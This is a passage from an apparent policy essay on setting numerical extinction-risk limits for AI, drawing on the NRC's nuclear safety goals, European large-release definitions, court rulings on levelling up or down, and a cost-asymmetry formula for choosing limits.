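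The extended limits can also give perverse results. Russell has estimated the extinction risk from asteroids and similar natural dangers at about 1 in 100 million a year. An AI system that removed this risk completely but added a new one of 1 in 100 billion a year would make humanity about 1,000 times less likely to die out in a given year. Yet the system's risk would be eight times even the laxest limit in the table, because an FN curve counts only the deaths that an activity might cause, not the ones it prevents.

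Choosing a slope is a moral judgement. A slope steeper than −1 treats a large disaster as worse than the sum of its deaths, which seems right if survivors depend on institutions that the disaster would destroy. But the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that avoiding large disasters can conflict with sharing risk fairly. Suppose a government must either let one particular person die or expose two people to independent 50% risks of death. The expected toll is one death either way. The second option is fairer, but it creates a 25% chance that both will die.

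Under the Dutch slope, each tenfold increase in the death toll makes every death count ten times as much. If the slope is extended to an extinction that kills 8 billion people, each death counts 800 million times as much as one in an accident that kills ten. Someone might defend a weight of that order by counting future generations, as Kent did when he tightened his own limit by a factor of 10 million. But that argument depends on a view about the value of the future, and the Dutch rule for chemical plants doesn't contain one.

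## How the nuclear large release goal was set, and what became of it

Anyone who wants to hold AI to the large release goal needs to know whether the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, had good reasons for it. In 1986 the agency proposed the figure of 1 in a million without saying what counts as a large release, and in 1993 it gave up trying to define the term. It had better reasons for the quantitative health objectives it adopted in the same policy.

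### One number for several kinds of accident

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public, and Congress left regulators to decide what that meant. For two decades they made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and checked that plants could withstand them, without estimating how likely the accidents were. Nobody had a method for doing so until 1975, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that Hossein Nourbakhsh wrote for the agency's safety advisers in 2025.

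Some engineers proposed numbers before then. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested judging reactors by how often they might have accidents of each size, measured by the radioactive iodine released. His criterion resembled an FN curve, with iodine in place of deaths.

The figure of 1 in a million per reactor-year appeared in 1973, in a report by the staff of the NRC's predecessor on reactors that fail to shut down when they should. Over the next 16 years, regulators and their advisers applied the same figure to very different accidents:

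| Year | Who | Accident that should happen less than once per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Regulatory staff | One that exposes someone to more than 25 rem of radiation (or 300 rem to the thyroid) |
| 1976 | Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | One about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner |
| April 1986 | The same committee | A "very large" release |
| August 1986 | NRC | A "large" release, undefined |
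| 1989 | NRC staff | A release that could kill at least one person outside the plant soon afterwards |

A dose of 25 rem is five times what an American nuclear worker may receive in a year, but far too little to kill anyone quickly. An airliner crash might kill a hundred people. If the figure of 1 in a million had been based on the harm, it should have changed when the harm changed. More likely, engineers used it to mean "extremely unlikely" and then looked for a suitable accident to apply it to.

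The best argument for the number came from General Atomics, a reactor manufacturer, in 1980 and 1981. Its engineers considered the whole expected lifetime of the American nuclear programme. They estimated that an accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 per reactor had about a 50% chance of happening during that time, which implies a programme of roughly 7,000 reactor-years. An accident with a yearly chance of 1 in a million per reactor would have only a 0.7% chance, so the company described such accidents as 99% certain never to occur.

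This is a real reason for choosing 1 in a million over 1 in 10,000, although General Atomics used it to decide which accidents designers should plan for, not to justify the NRC's later goal. The argument also depends on the size of the programme. The world's reactors have already run for about 20,000 reactor-years, nearly three times the total General Atomics considered. Anyone applying the argument to AI would have to say how many models developers will ever run, and for how long.

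### Goals written after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission and an NRC inquiry both told the agency to explain its safety philosophy more clearly. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert group that Congress had set up to advise on reactor hazards, wrote the first draft of a set of goals in 1980.

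The committee compared nuclear power with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large reactor generates in a year. It proposed that a nuclear plant should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths, and ideally fewer than 2, for the same amount of electricity.

The committee also wanted operators to keep reducing risk below these levels as long as this cost no more than $1 million for each delayed cancer death prevented and $5 million for each early death prevented. It gave large accidents extra weight by raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2, so 1,000 early deaths in one accident would count as about 4,000. If the formula were extended to the deaths of eight billion people, each death would count about 100 times as much as a death on its own. The Dutch FN curve gives large accidents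 much more weight than this.

Other groups proposed very different limits on the yearly risk to one person. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, suggested 1 in 100,000. Chauncey Starr had compared voluntary and involuntary risks in 1969 and by then worked for the electricity industry's research institute. He suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, because people normally accept that much risk in everyday life, and a much stricter target for designers. The NRC eventually chose 1 in 2 million for the risk of prompt death, 200 times stricter than Starr's upper bound.

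The agency reached that figure through an unusually open process. It held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, and published a proposal for comment in 1982. It revised the goals in 1983, then spent two years checking how they would have affected past decisions before issuing the final policy in August 1986.

### Where the 0.1% came from

The policy begins with two qualitative goals. The first is that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. The second is that their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

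The health objectives put numbers on these goals. As yearly risks, the two 0.1% caps work out as follows:

- **Prompt death:** 1 in 2 million, for the average person living within a mile of the plant.
- **Cancer:** 1 in 500,000, for people living within 10 miles. About 2 in 1,000 Americans died of cancer each year at the time.

The commissioners justified 0.1% by saying it was low enough that people living or working near a plant "would have no special concern" about being close to it. They didn't derive the figure from anything more basic, and they added that a risk above 0.1% wouldn't necessarily be significant. So 0.1% marks a clearly small risk, not the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable. That makes it a good basis for a goal, but anyone who wanted to make it a binding limit would have to explain why 0.2% should be forbidden, which the commissioners never claimed.

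Tying the objective to other risks also has the odd effect of loosening it when those risks rise. If twice as many Americans died in car crashes and other accidents, a reactor could expose its neighbours to twice the risk and still meet the objective.

A more serious problem for AI is that neither objective depends on how many people are at risk. The cancer objective allows an expected 0.02 deaths a year if 10,000 people live within 10 miles of a plant, and 2 if a million do. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective limits individual risk, even though the NRC presented it as a limit on risk to society. Callan (1997), the agency's chief of staff operations, listed this in *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective* among the concerns that a revised policy might address.

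An AI system with a 1 in 2 million chance each year of killing everyone would expose every person on Earth to the same risk of prompt death that the NRC accepts for a reactor's neighbours. The system would meet that health objective, even though its expected toll would be 4,000 deaths a year. A regulator who cares about extinction therefore can't simply adopt the prompt-death objective, because it sets the same limit for a danger to all of humanity as for a danger to one village.

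In 1983 the NRC also excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material from the goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks, and promised to keep them very low by other means. Using an AI model to build a weapon is more like sabotage than equipment failure.

### Why the NRC gave up on a large release

The large release goal entered the policy late. The advisory committee recommended it in a letter in April 1986, four months before the final version. The NRC hadn't included it in the 1982 proposal or the 1983 goals, so the two-year trial didn't cover it. Even in the final version, in August, the commissioners proposed it only for "further staff examination", as a guideline to help the staff apply the health objectives.

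At first, the agency thought the goal was a reasonable simplification. *Implementation of the Safety Goals* (Chilk, 1990), a memo conveying the commissioners' decisions, describes it as stricter than either health objective, but by less than a factor of ten. The commissioners asked the staff to define a large release based only on the release itself, regardless of the plant's location.

In 1993 the staff reported that the goal was far stricter than anyone had realised. They had analysed possible definitions of a large release at a representative site, and under every one, a limit of 1 in a million would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives.

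A rough calculation shows how this can happen. A person's yearly risk is the frequency of releases multiplied by the chance that a release kills that person. If releases happen once in a million years, each one would have to kill half the people within a mile for their average risk to reach the objective's limit of 1 in 2 million. Most releases would kill far fewer, because the wind carries radioactive material in one direction and many people would have time to leave. Suppose 1,000 people live within a mile and a release just large enough to count kills one of them. Their average risk is then 1 in a billion a year, 500 times lower than the objective allows.

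The advisory committee concluded that defining a large release was pointless because the resulting goal would either be stricter than the health objectives and replace them, or match them and be redundant. The commissioners agreed in June 1993 to end the work.

The goal was dropped for reasons other than reactors' inability to meet it. The industry's own design target for future reactors was that nobody half a mile away should receive more than 25 rem in any event with a probability above 1 in a million a year. Regulatory staff had used the same dose in 1973. General Electric said that one of its new designs met the goal even without a definition of "large release", because the dose it had used as a threshold was much smaller than any large release would cause.

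The industry had also adopted a core damage target of 1 in 100,000 a year for new designs, ten times stricter than the NRC's own figure. Chilk records that the commissioners applauded this but refused to base new requirements on it, even though the stricter target came from their own field and manufacturers had already accepted it.

The NRC gave up trying to define the large release goal and stopped using it for operating plants, but never formally withdrew it. The staff tried to remove it from the policy in 2000, and the commissioners initially agreed, but in 2001 they decided not to issue a revised policy, so the 1986 text remains unchanged. Under a 2012 decision, the NRC also still considers large release frequency for new reactors until their operators first load fuel.

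### The measures that replaced it

The NRC now relies mainly on measures that engineers can calculate without modelling the wind, the local population and the evacuation:

- The core should suffer severe damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years.
- If the core is damaged, the chance that the containment building fails should be less than 1 in 10.
- A large *early* release, meaning one that happens before people nearby can evacuate, should occur less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

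Multiplying the core damage and containment figures gives 1 in 100,000, the same as the figure for a large early release. A plant that only just met the first two would therefore miss the old large release goal by a factor of ten. Separate figures also stop an operator from relying on a strong building to make up for an unreliable reactor, or the other way round.

The early release figure has a clearer basis than the goal it replaced. The staff used existing risk studies to estimate how rare such releases would have to be for a plant to meet the prompt-death objective "without undue conservatism". If the chance of a release were 1 in 100,000 a year, each release could kill an average of one in 20 people living within a mile before their yearly risk reached 1 in 2 million.

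The core damage figure has a different purpose. The Atomic Industrial Forum had argued for 1 in 10,000 so that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island would happen only once in several decades across all the reactors it expected. The 1986 policy also mentions that severe accidents can damage public confidence and destabilise the industry. Callan pointed out that the core damage figure is stricter than the health objectives, so some plants would meet the health objectives but not the core damage figure. Part of this strictness protects the industry from its own accidents. That is a sensible aim, but it doesn't measure how much a life is worth protecting.

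None of these figures is a condition for getting a licence. The commissioners thought in 1990 that risk estimates were still too uncertain for that. The binding standard is "adequate protection", which the NRC judges case by case and regardless of cost. The agency must weigh the cost of improvements beyond that standard, and the goals help it decide how far to go. An operator whose plant exceeds the core damage or early release figure can still ask to change its licence, but the NRC expects the change to reduce the risk or leave it the same. A law requiring AI developers to prove that they meet a numerical risk limit before operating would impose a requirement that American law has not imposed on nuclear operators.

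### Countries that defined a large release

A large release can be defined, although the NRC failed to do so. Finland, Canada and Japan all set the threshold at 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, an isotope that can keep people away from their land for decades. This threshold is roughly a hundredth of the amount that escaped from Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

| Country | Larger releases should happen less often than | Legal force |
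|---|---|---|
| Finland | Once in 2 million reactor-years | Design requirement in the regulator's guide, though an operator may propose an equally safe alternative |
| Canada | Once in a million reactor-years | Safety goal for the design of new plants |
| Japan | Once in a million reactor-years, excluding terrorism | Goal that the regulator adopted in 2013 |

These definitions avoid the problem the NRC couldn't solve because they don't require predicting quick deaths near the plant. They mainly protect land and homes, which the American health objectives don't cover. Callan noted that Chernobyl had shown land contamination to be a major consequence of nuclear accidents, yet the NRC had no goal for it. After Fukushima the agency considered adding one, but in 2013 it decided only to update its guidance on cost-benefit analysis.

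Supporters of a strict limit for AI would therefore do better to cite Finland or Canada than the United States. They would still need a similar definition for AI, based on something investigators could measure after an accident.

### The goals and the accident record

Five commercial power reactors have suffered major core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Over about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, that is one melt per 4,000 reactor-years, or about one per 7,000 if Fukushima is counted as a single accident. Both rates are somewhat worse than the American goal of one per 10,000.

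The record for large releases is much further from the goal. Chernobyl and Fukushima each released far more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium, so the world has had about one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years, a hundred times the frequency set by the goal.

The comparison is unfair to the goals in some respects. The NRC never set goals for Soviet reactors, and the Chernobyl reactor had no containment building like those around American reactors. Operators have also made many plants safer since these accidents. But the count leaves out partial meltdowns at some early and smaller reactors, and including them would make the record look worse.

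The American record alone is too short to show whether US plants meet the goal. US reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one major core melt and no large release. One core melt is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year. Even if large releases were a hundred times more likely than the goal allows, the chance of seeing none in 5,000 reactor-years would be about 60%. People who say nuclear power keeps its risk below 1 in a million are therefore relying on calculations.

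### Looser American rules in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to speed up reactor licensing and reconsider its radiation limits. The agency has since changed several of its rules, partly because data centres for AI need so much electricity.

In October 2026 the NRC amended Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules for advanced reactors, along with its older licensing rules. Companies can now reuse test results from demonstration reactors built under the Department of Energy or the Department of War. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences that could affect safety. The health objectives still have a role for advanced reactors, since guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 tests designs against the same figures, 1 in 2 million for early death and 1 in 500,000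 for cancer.

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards drafted the first safety goals. In November, the NRC also decided to limit the committee's reviews to new kinds of reactor and significant safety issues, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes.

The most disputed change is the NRC's proposal, published on 1 July 2026, to drop the ALARA rule for radiation doses. Operators would still have to keep each worker below 5 rem a year and each member of the public below 0.1 rem, but they would no longer have a general duty to keep doses as far below those limits as they reasonably could. Instead, they would have to take specific precautions as doses rose past set levels. For example, workers receiving more than 0.1 rem a year would need radiation training, according to the American Institute of Physics.

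The scientific dispute is about very small doses. ALARA assumes that any extra radiation adds some cancer risk, in proportion to the dose. Researchers find it hard to tell whether low doses or something else causes cancers (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). The NRC argues that the assumption can make operators overcautious.

Supporters mostly complain that "reasonably" is vague. In *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026), Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, said ALARA had created a "moving target". The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was removing ambiguity without lowering safety. The industry's trade association said companies would continue to reduce doses. They have a financial reason to do so, because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive.

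Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists would rather improve ALARA than abolish it. He thinks critics have misunderstood the principle, because it already lets operators weigh costs. He also objects to a related change that would loosen the standard for a plant's radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year. The NRC replies that the standard is based on a hypothetical person living at the plant's boundary, and that real doses would be much lower.

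The strongest criticism concerns the limit for workers. International advisers recommend an average of 2 rem a year, less than half the American limit. The NRC had earlier decided that matching them wasn't worth the cost, because workers already received less than that. But ALARA was in force then, and if the agency removes it, it can't assume doses will stay that low when it defends the 5 rem limit. Kathryn Higley, who heads the US council on radiation protection, made a similar point to McDermott, although she likes other parts of the proposal and noted that heat stress from heavy protective clothing can harm a worker more than a low dose of radiation would.

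In July the NRC expected to finish the rule within months. The rule was still a proposal when Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) appeared in late August, and the NRC seems not to have issued a final version by early December.

The proposal covers routine doses and would not change the goals for accidents, but it matters to anyone who wants to borrow a nuclear limit. For 50 years the 5 rem limit has come with a duty to reduce doses further, and the average worker's dose has been far below the limit. A country that copied only the number would give its workers much less protection than American workers have had. The same could happen with AI if a regulator copied a nuclear risk figure without the inspections, containment buildings and emergency plans that accompany it.

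### What each side can take from this

Critics of levelling up can cite the large release goal in their favor. Regulators kept the number but changed the harm it applied to, and the NRC's staff concluded that it was much stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to serve. The agency also did not treat strictness as good in itself, since it declined to adopt the industry's stricter core damage target.

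Economists who want society to spend about the same to prevent a death from any hazard can point to the 1980 draft, which included a price for preventing a death. The final policy left out that price, after the advisory committee warned that cost-benefit analysis might come to dominate safety decisions. Those who think differences between limits are often justified can cite the goal that nuclear power be no riskier than competing ways to make electricity. That goal compares nuclear power with its alternatives, and AI may have no close alternative.

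Supporters of a strict limit for AI should rely on the health objectives instead of the large release number, which nobody at the NRC could define. The NRC debated the health objectives in public and tested them for two years. The principle behind them, that a new technology should add very little to the risks people already face, could apply to almost anything, including AI.

The 0.1% rule is hard to apply to AI because the limit depends on which existing risk is the baseline. If the baseline is a person's chance of dying in an accident, the rule limits AI's yearly extinction risk to 1 in 2 million. If it is the natural risk of extinction, which Russell puts at about 1 in 100 million a year, the limit is 1 in 100 billion, 50,000 times stricter. The NRC had an easier choice because a reactor accident kills individuals through injury and cancer, and people already die of both.

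## Which way should an inconsistency be resolved?

Suppose two chemical plants, one north and one south of a city, are alike in every way that matters. Either could have an accident that kills 100 of its 1,000 neighbours. But the regulator allows such an accident once in a million years at the north plant and once in 10,000 years at the south plant.

When two risk limits are inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong. The regulator should tighten the lax limit to match the strict one if only the lax limit is wrong, and do the reverse if only the strict limit is wrong. Both could also be wrong. The inconsistency is therefore a reason to re-examine both limits, but not to prefer either.

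### What consistency requires

The philosopher John Broome gave a general account of such cases in "Normative Requirements" (1999). He argued that rationality often places a demand on a combination of attitudes, not on any one of them. Suppose a woman believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining the street is wet. She shouldn't hold both beliefs and also deny that the street is wet. But it doesn't follow that she ought to believe the street is wet, because she could look out of the window, see sunshine and stop believing that it is raining. Philosophers call this a wide-scope requirement, because "ought" covers the whole combination.

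The regulator has three beliefs that don't fit together:

- The two plants are alike in every way that matters.
- The right limit for the north plant is 1 in a million.
- The right limit for the south plant is 1 in 10,000.

Giving up any one of the conflicting beliefs would restore consistency. People who think limits often differ for good reasons give up the belief that the cases are alike.

The argument for levelling up can sound as if it rests on the narrower rule that a regulator should apply one plant's limit to every similar plant, but that rule supports levelling down equally well. Under it, the regulator would have to apply the north plant's limit of 1 in a million to the south plant, and the south plant's limit of 1 in 10,000 to the north plant. Doing both would swap the limits and leave the regulator as inconsistent as before. The rule would also turn an arbitrary choice into a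 reason, since a regulator who chose 1 in a trillion for one plant on a whim would then have to impose it on all the others.

So a regulator needs some other reason to move one way or the other. One way to look for it is reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). You go back and forth between your judgements about particular cases and your general principles, revising whichever you trust less, until they fit.

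The regulator might start with the principle behind the US nuclear health objectives, that a plant should add no more than 0.1%, or 1 in 2 million a year, to its neighbours' risk of accidental death. An accident at either plant would kill a tenth of the neighbours, so the principle allows one accident every 200,000 years. That is 20 times stricter than the south plant's limit and 5 times laxer than the north plant's, so a regulator who trusted the principle would tighten the first and relax the second. If she was more confident in the north plant's limit of 1 in a million than in the principle, she could keep that limit and lower the 0.1% to 0.02%.

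The method gives weight to a limit because someone has thought it through, and whoever set the strictest limit may not have done that. It also can't guarantee agreement. People's starting judgements about the acceptable risk of extinction range from Aaronson's 2% to Kent's 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, and each person could make their own beliefs consistent without moving much closer to the others.

### How courts choose

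Judges face the same choice when a law treats one group better than another without a good reason. They can give the benefit to both groups or to neither.

In 1979 the US Supreme Court heard a case about a federal programme that helped families with needy children if the father lost his job, but not if the mother did. Two Massachusetts couples had sued because in each family the mother had been the breadwinner. All nine justices agreed that the rule was unconstitutional, and five voted to extend the benefit to families with an unemployed mother. Ending the programme would have cut off about 300,000 children. The other four would have stopped the payments until Congress decided whom to help, since it had restricted the programme to fathers partly to save money.

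Massachusetts suggested a compromise in which it would pay only when the family's main earner lost work. The majority refused because this would have taken money from some families already entitled to it, and the justices thought Congress should make any such change to the law.

The Supreme Court of the United States went the other way in *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017). Under the law that applied when Luis Morales-Santana was born abroad, an unmarried American mother could pass on her citizenship if she had lived in the United States for one year. An unmarried American father needed ten years, at least five of them after the age of 14. Morales-Santana's father had left Puerto Rico 20 days too early to qualify. Morales-Santana had lived in the United States since he was 13 and was facing deportation. The justices agreed that the law discriminated against fathers, but they took the one-year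 rule away from mothers in future cases instead of extending it to fathers, so Morales-Santana did not gain citizenship.

American judges decide between the two remedies by asking what the legislature would have done if it had known its law was unconstitutional. They look at how committed the legislature was to the main rule and how much each remedy would disrupt the rest of the law. They usually extend the benefit. In the citizenship case, however, the favourable treatment was an exception to the main rule. Extending it to unmarried fathers would have left married couples, who also had to meet the ten-year rule, worse off than unmarried ones. The Supreme Court doubted that Congress could have wanted that.

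This test gives little support to tightening other risk limits to match the strictest. The strictest limit is almost by definition an exception, so a judge who applied the test to hazards would probably start from a more common figure. Rebuilding every dam to meet a nuclear limit would also be very disruptive. AI is different because it has no existing numerical limits for a new one to disrupt, though a strict limit could certainly disrupt the industry.

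European judges started with a firmer preference for levelling up. In *Defrenne v Sabena* (1976), an airline had paid a Belgian air hostess less than male cabin stewards for identical work. The Court of Justice rejected the idea that an employer could comply with the equal-pay rule except by raising the lower salary, because the rule belonged to a part of the European treaty about *improving* working conditions.

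They later limited this preference. The Court of Justice's *Smith and Others v Avdel Systems Limited* (1994) dealt with a British company whose pension scheme had let women retire at 60 and men at 65. In May 1990 the court had ruled in another case that such a difference was discrimination. Avdel responded by raising the women's age to 65 from July 1991, which reduced the pension of a woman who retired at 60 by 20%. The judges divided each worker's career into three periods:

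| Years of work | Pension age |
|---|---|
| Before 17 May 1990 | The old unequal ages could stand |
| 17 May 1990 to 30 June 1991 | 60 for both sexes |
| From 1 July 1991 | Any equal age, including 65 |

So the employer had to level up for the period between the ruling and its own reform, but it could level down for work done after that. It wasn't allowed to soften the change for women, because that would have prolonged the inequality.

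Delaying a formal change to a pension scheme can be expensive for an employer. In *Safeway Ltd v Andrew Richard Newton and Safeway Pension Trustees Ltd* (2019), Safeway had told its staff in 1991 that everyone's pension age would be 65, but it didn't formally amend the scheme until May 1996, and then tried to backdate the change. The Court of Justice held that an employer can't normally take away pension rights retroactively, even if national law and the scheme's own rules permit it.

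A similar rule could work for AI. Developers would have to meet the strictest comparable limit until a regulator set one for AI on its merits, which could be laxer. This is close to the default that Campos and colleagues propose, but a developer who wanted a laxer limit would have to persuade a public body instead of writing its own cost-benefit analysis. Delay would then mainly hurt the developer. But while an employer can always pay the higher pension, a developer might be able to meet the strictest limit only by stopping.

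### Equal people and equal hazards

The comparison with discrimination law has a more basic flaw. A woman who earns less than a man for the same work has a complaint even if her salary is generous, because her employer treats her worse than him. Regulating reactors more strictly than dams doesn't wrong the dams, because they aren't people.

Different limits for two hazards don't always mean different protection for two groups of people. If everyone in a town lives below a laxly regulated dam and beside a strictly regulated reactor, they all bear the same total risk. Equal limits can also leave people unequally protected. If every chemical site in a country just meets a risk limit of 1 in a million a year, a family living beside five sites bears five times the risk of a family living beside one. Someone who wants to treat people equally should therefore limit each person's total risk and let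 regulators divide it among the hazards in the cheapest way.

Extinction would kill everyone, so a developer who runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of it exposes the whole world equally, including its own staff. Equality still matters in deciding who profits from the risk and who gets a say in it. But stricter nuclear rules for protecting a reactor's neighbours don't show that some people get less protection from AI than others.

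The European judges based their preference for higher pay on the treaty's commitment to better working conditions. Equality alone wouldn't favour higher pay, since an employer can also make two salaries equal by cutting one. A supporter of levelling up needs a similar commitment for safety, perhaps that limits should only become stricter. Regulators haven't accepted that in practice. The FDA, for example, had reasons for making its cancer limit for livestock drugs a hundred times laxer in the 1970s.

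### Why sensible limits clash

Limits can be inconsistent even when every regulator has been careful. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, studied how this happens with fines and court awards. One cause is that people judge a case by comparing it with others of the same kind. Most people call an eagle large and a cabin small, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings.

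People also find it hard to turn a moral judgement into a number. They mostly agree on which of two injury cases deserves the heavier punishment, but they have no shared sense of whether "heavy" means $100,000 or $1 million. Mock juries given the same case sometimes chose awards that differed by a factor of 100 or more.

The experiment involved 1,035 people in Texas who were eligible for jury service. Each judged one case alone and then compared it with a case of a different kind. In one pair, the first case involved a child who needed hospital treatment because a childproof cap had failed, and the second involved a company that had sold repainted cars as new. Averaged over three injury cases, the median award to punish the company was $1 million when people judged the injury alone and $2.25 million when they compared it with a financial loss. Awards for the financial cases didn't change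 significantly.

Official fines showed a similar pattern. A serious breach of workplace safety rules carried a maximum fine of $7,000, while illegally importing a wild bird could bring a fine of $25,000. Each agency's penalties made sense on their own, and Sunstein and colleagues knew of no one who had compared them.

Something like this probably happened with risk limits. An aviation engineer and a nuclear engineer might both want a disaster to be "extremely unlikely", but the first might write 1 in a billion per flight-hour and the second 1 in a million per reactor-year. If they differ mainly in how they turn words into numbers, the stricter figure isn't evidence that its author cared more about safety or thought harder about it.

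Comparison raised the awards for the more serious harm and hardly lowered the others, which seems to support levelling up, but the order of the cases may explain the result. People see a bigger contrast when they compare a major thing with a minor one than the other way round, and those who raised their injury awards had seen the financial case first. Earlier research by the same group on juries gives another reason for caution. When jurors began with different figures, the final award tended towards the higher ones and was sometimes higher than anything a juror had proposed. A committee comparing risk limits could move towards the stricter ones in the same way, without anyone having given a reason for it.

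Comparison can also make people more lenient. American law used to impose the same five-year minimum sentence for 5 grams of crack cocaine as for 500 grams of powder cocaine. Many people who compared the two concluded that the crack sentences were too harsh, not that the powder sentences were too mild. In 2010 Congress raised the crack threshold to 28 grams and left the powder threshold alone.

Sunstein and colleagues recommend a Civil Penalties Commission, which would publish all the government's fines together and correct the worst anomalies. Until then, agencies could use their existing discretion to set workplace fines near the top of the permitted range and wild-bird fines near the bottom. The proposal would therefore move penalties in both directions. It is modest because the group doubts that people's moral intuitions form a consistent system, and without one, reflective equilibrium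 may be impossible. But they expect routine comparisons to weaken interest groups, which benefit when nobody can tell whether a fine is high or low.

A commission on risk limits could start by converting them to the same units. In 1986 an official at the White House budget office compiled a table of what various regulations cost per life saved, and it came to dominate many debates about them. But such a table can only show where limits differ, so the commission would still need a reason to raise or lower a limit.

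### If too lax is worse than too strict

The best reason to resolve an inconsistency toward the stricter limit is that an overly lax limit does more damage than an overly strict one. How far a regulator should move in that direction depends on how much more damage laxness does and how unsure she is of the right limit.

Suppose she measures her mistakes in orders of magnitude. If the right limit is 1 in a million, then 1 in 100,000 is one order too lax and 1 in 10 million is one order too strict. Each order of excess laxness costs c(lax), and each order of excess strictness costs c(strict). She starts with a lax limit and tightens it a little at a time. If the right limit is stricter still, each step saves her some of c(lax), and otherwise it costs her some of c(strict). She should stop when the expected saving equals the expected cost:

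P × c(lax) = (1 − P) × c(strict)

P is the probability that the right limit is stricter than the one she has reached. Rearranging gives:

P = c(strict) / (c(strict) + c(lax))

Shopkeepers can use the same formula to decide how many newspapers to order when running out costs more than having some left over.

Say laxness is nine times as costly as strictness. Then P is 1/10, so she should choose a limit that has only a 10% chance of being too lax. If she thinks the right limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion, measured in orders of magnitude, that range covers five orders. She should go nine tenths of the way along it, or 4.5 orders, which takes her to about 1 in 300 million. Other cost ratios give other answers:

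| Cost of laxness compared with strictness | Chance that the best limit is too lax | Best limit |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 1 in 3 million |
| 3 times | 25% | 1 in 56 million |
| 9 times | 10% | 1 in 300 million |
| 99 times | 1% | 1 in 890 million |

This supports strict limits. A ratio of nine makes the best limit 100 times stricter than it would be if both mistakes were equally bad. But she should choose 1 in a billion only if P is zero, meaning that laxness is infinitely worse than strictness or that strictness does no harm.

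The range has to reflect what she believes about the right limit, not just the spread of existing limits, because the strictest of many limits has probably overshot. If her beliefs follow a bell curve centred on 1 in 3 million, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, a ratio of nine gives a best limit of about 1 in 60 million. Because a bell curve has no strictest value, a ratio of 999 would take her to about 1 in 4 billion. The best limit can therefore be laxer or stricter than the strictest one in force, and would match it only by coincidence.

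The harm from laxness should arguably grow faster than this, since each order of magnitude multiplies the chance of disaster by ten. If the first order of laxness does as much harm as an order of strictness, and each further order does ten times as much as the one before, the best limit for the original range moves from 1 in 3 million to about 1 in 31 million. That is still much less strict than 1 in a billion.

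The ratio of nine is only an illustration, and the true ratio may depend on how strict the limit already is. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, extinction costs $80 quadrillion. Loosening a yearly limit from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 then adds $720 billion a year in expected losses. That is nine times the cost of tightening the limit tenfold, if tightening costs $80 billion a year. But loosening it from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million adds only $7.2 billion a year. If tightening still costs $80 billion a year at that level, wrongly tightening the limit costs more than wrongly loosening it. This could easily reverse if the regulator also counts future generations.

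### Harm that nobody can undo

Laxness isn't infinitely worse than excessive strictness just because the harm is irreversible, which is the reason people who hold that view usually give. Every death is irreversible, and regulators still weigh deaths against costs. A large radioactive release can make land uninhabitable for decades, which is a terrible but finite loss.

Irreversible harm makes laxness infinitely worse than strictness only if no benefit, however large, could make up for the loss and strictness carries no risk of a comparable loss. Many people would say that no benefit could make up for extinction. But if they mean it literally, they should reject any avoidable chance of extinction, even 1 in a billion. They would then want a ban, as Russell's answer of "zero" implies, and would find the large release goal far too lax.

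The condition about strictness is harder to meet. If advanced AI could prevent a pandemic or an asteroid impact that would otherwise kill everyone, a limit that keeps it off the market also carries a risk of extinction. Both mistakes are then infinitely bad, so the formula no longer gives an answer. The regulator would have to estimate whether humanity is more likely to survive with the AI system or without it.

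Irreversibility matters in a more modest way because regulators learn. Suppose a regulator will discover the right limit in ten years. If her current limit is too strict, she can relax it then, and society will have lost some benefits for ten years. If it is too lax, she can tighten it, provided the disaster hasn't happened. Setting a yearly limit of 1 in 100,000 where 1 in a million was right adds about a 1 in 11,000 chance of disaster over the ten years, so she would almost certainly be able to correct the mistake in time. The possibility of an unfixable disaster can greatly increase the expected harm from a lax limit, but that harm stays finite if the disaster's harm is finite.

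This favours starting with a strict limit and relaxing it as evidence comes in, much as the European judges required the higher pension until the employer adopted an equal rule. This approach works only if someone does relax the limit. After scientists showed that the Delaney Clause could increase cancer, Congress took nine years to remove pesticide residues from it. A strict interim limit for AI should therefore come with a date by which the regulator must replace it or justify keeping it.

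## Could anyone show that an AI system meets a nuclear-grade limit?

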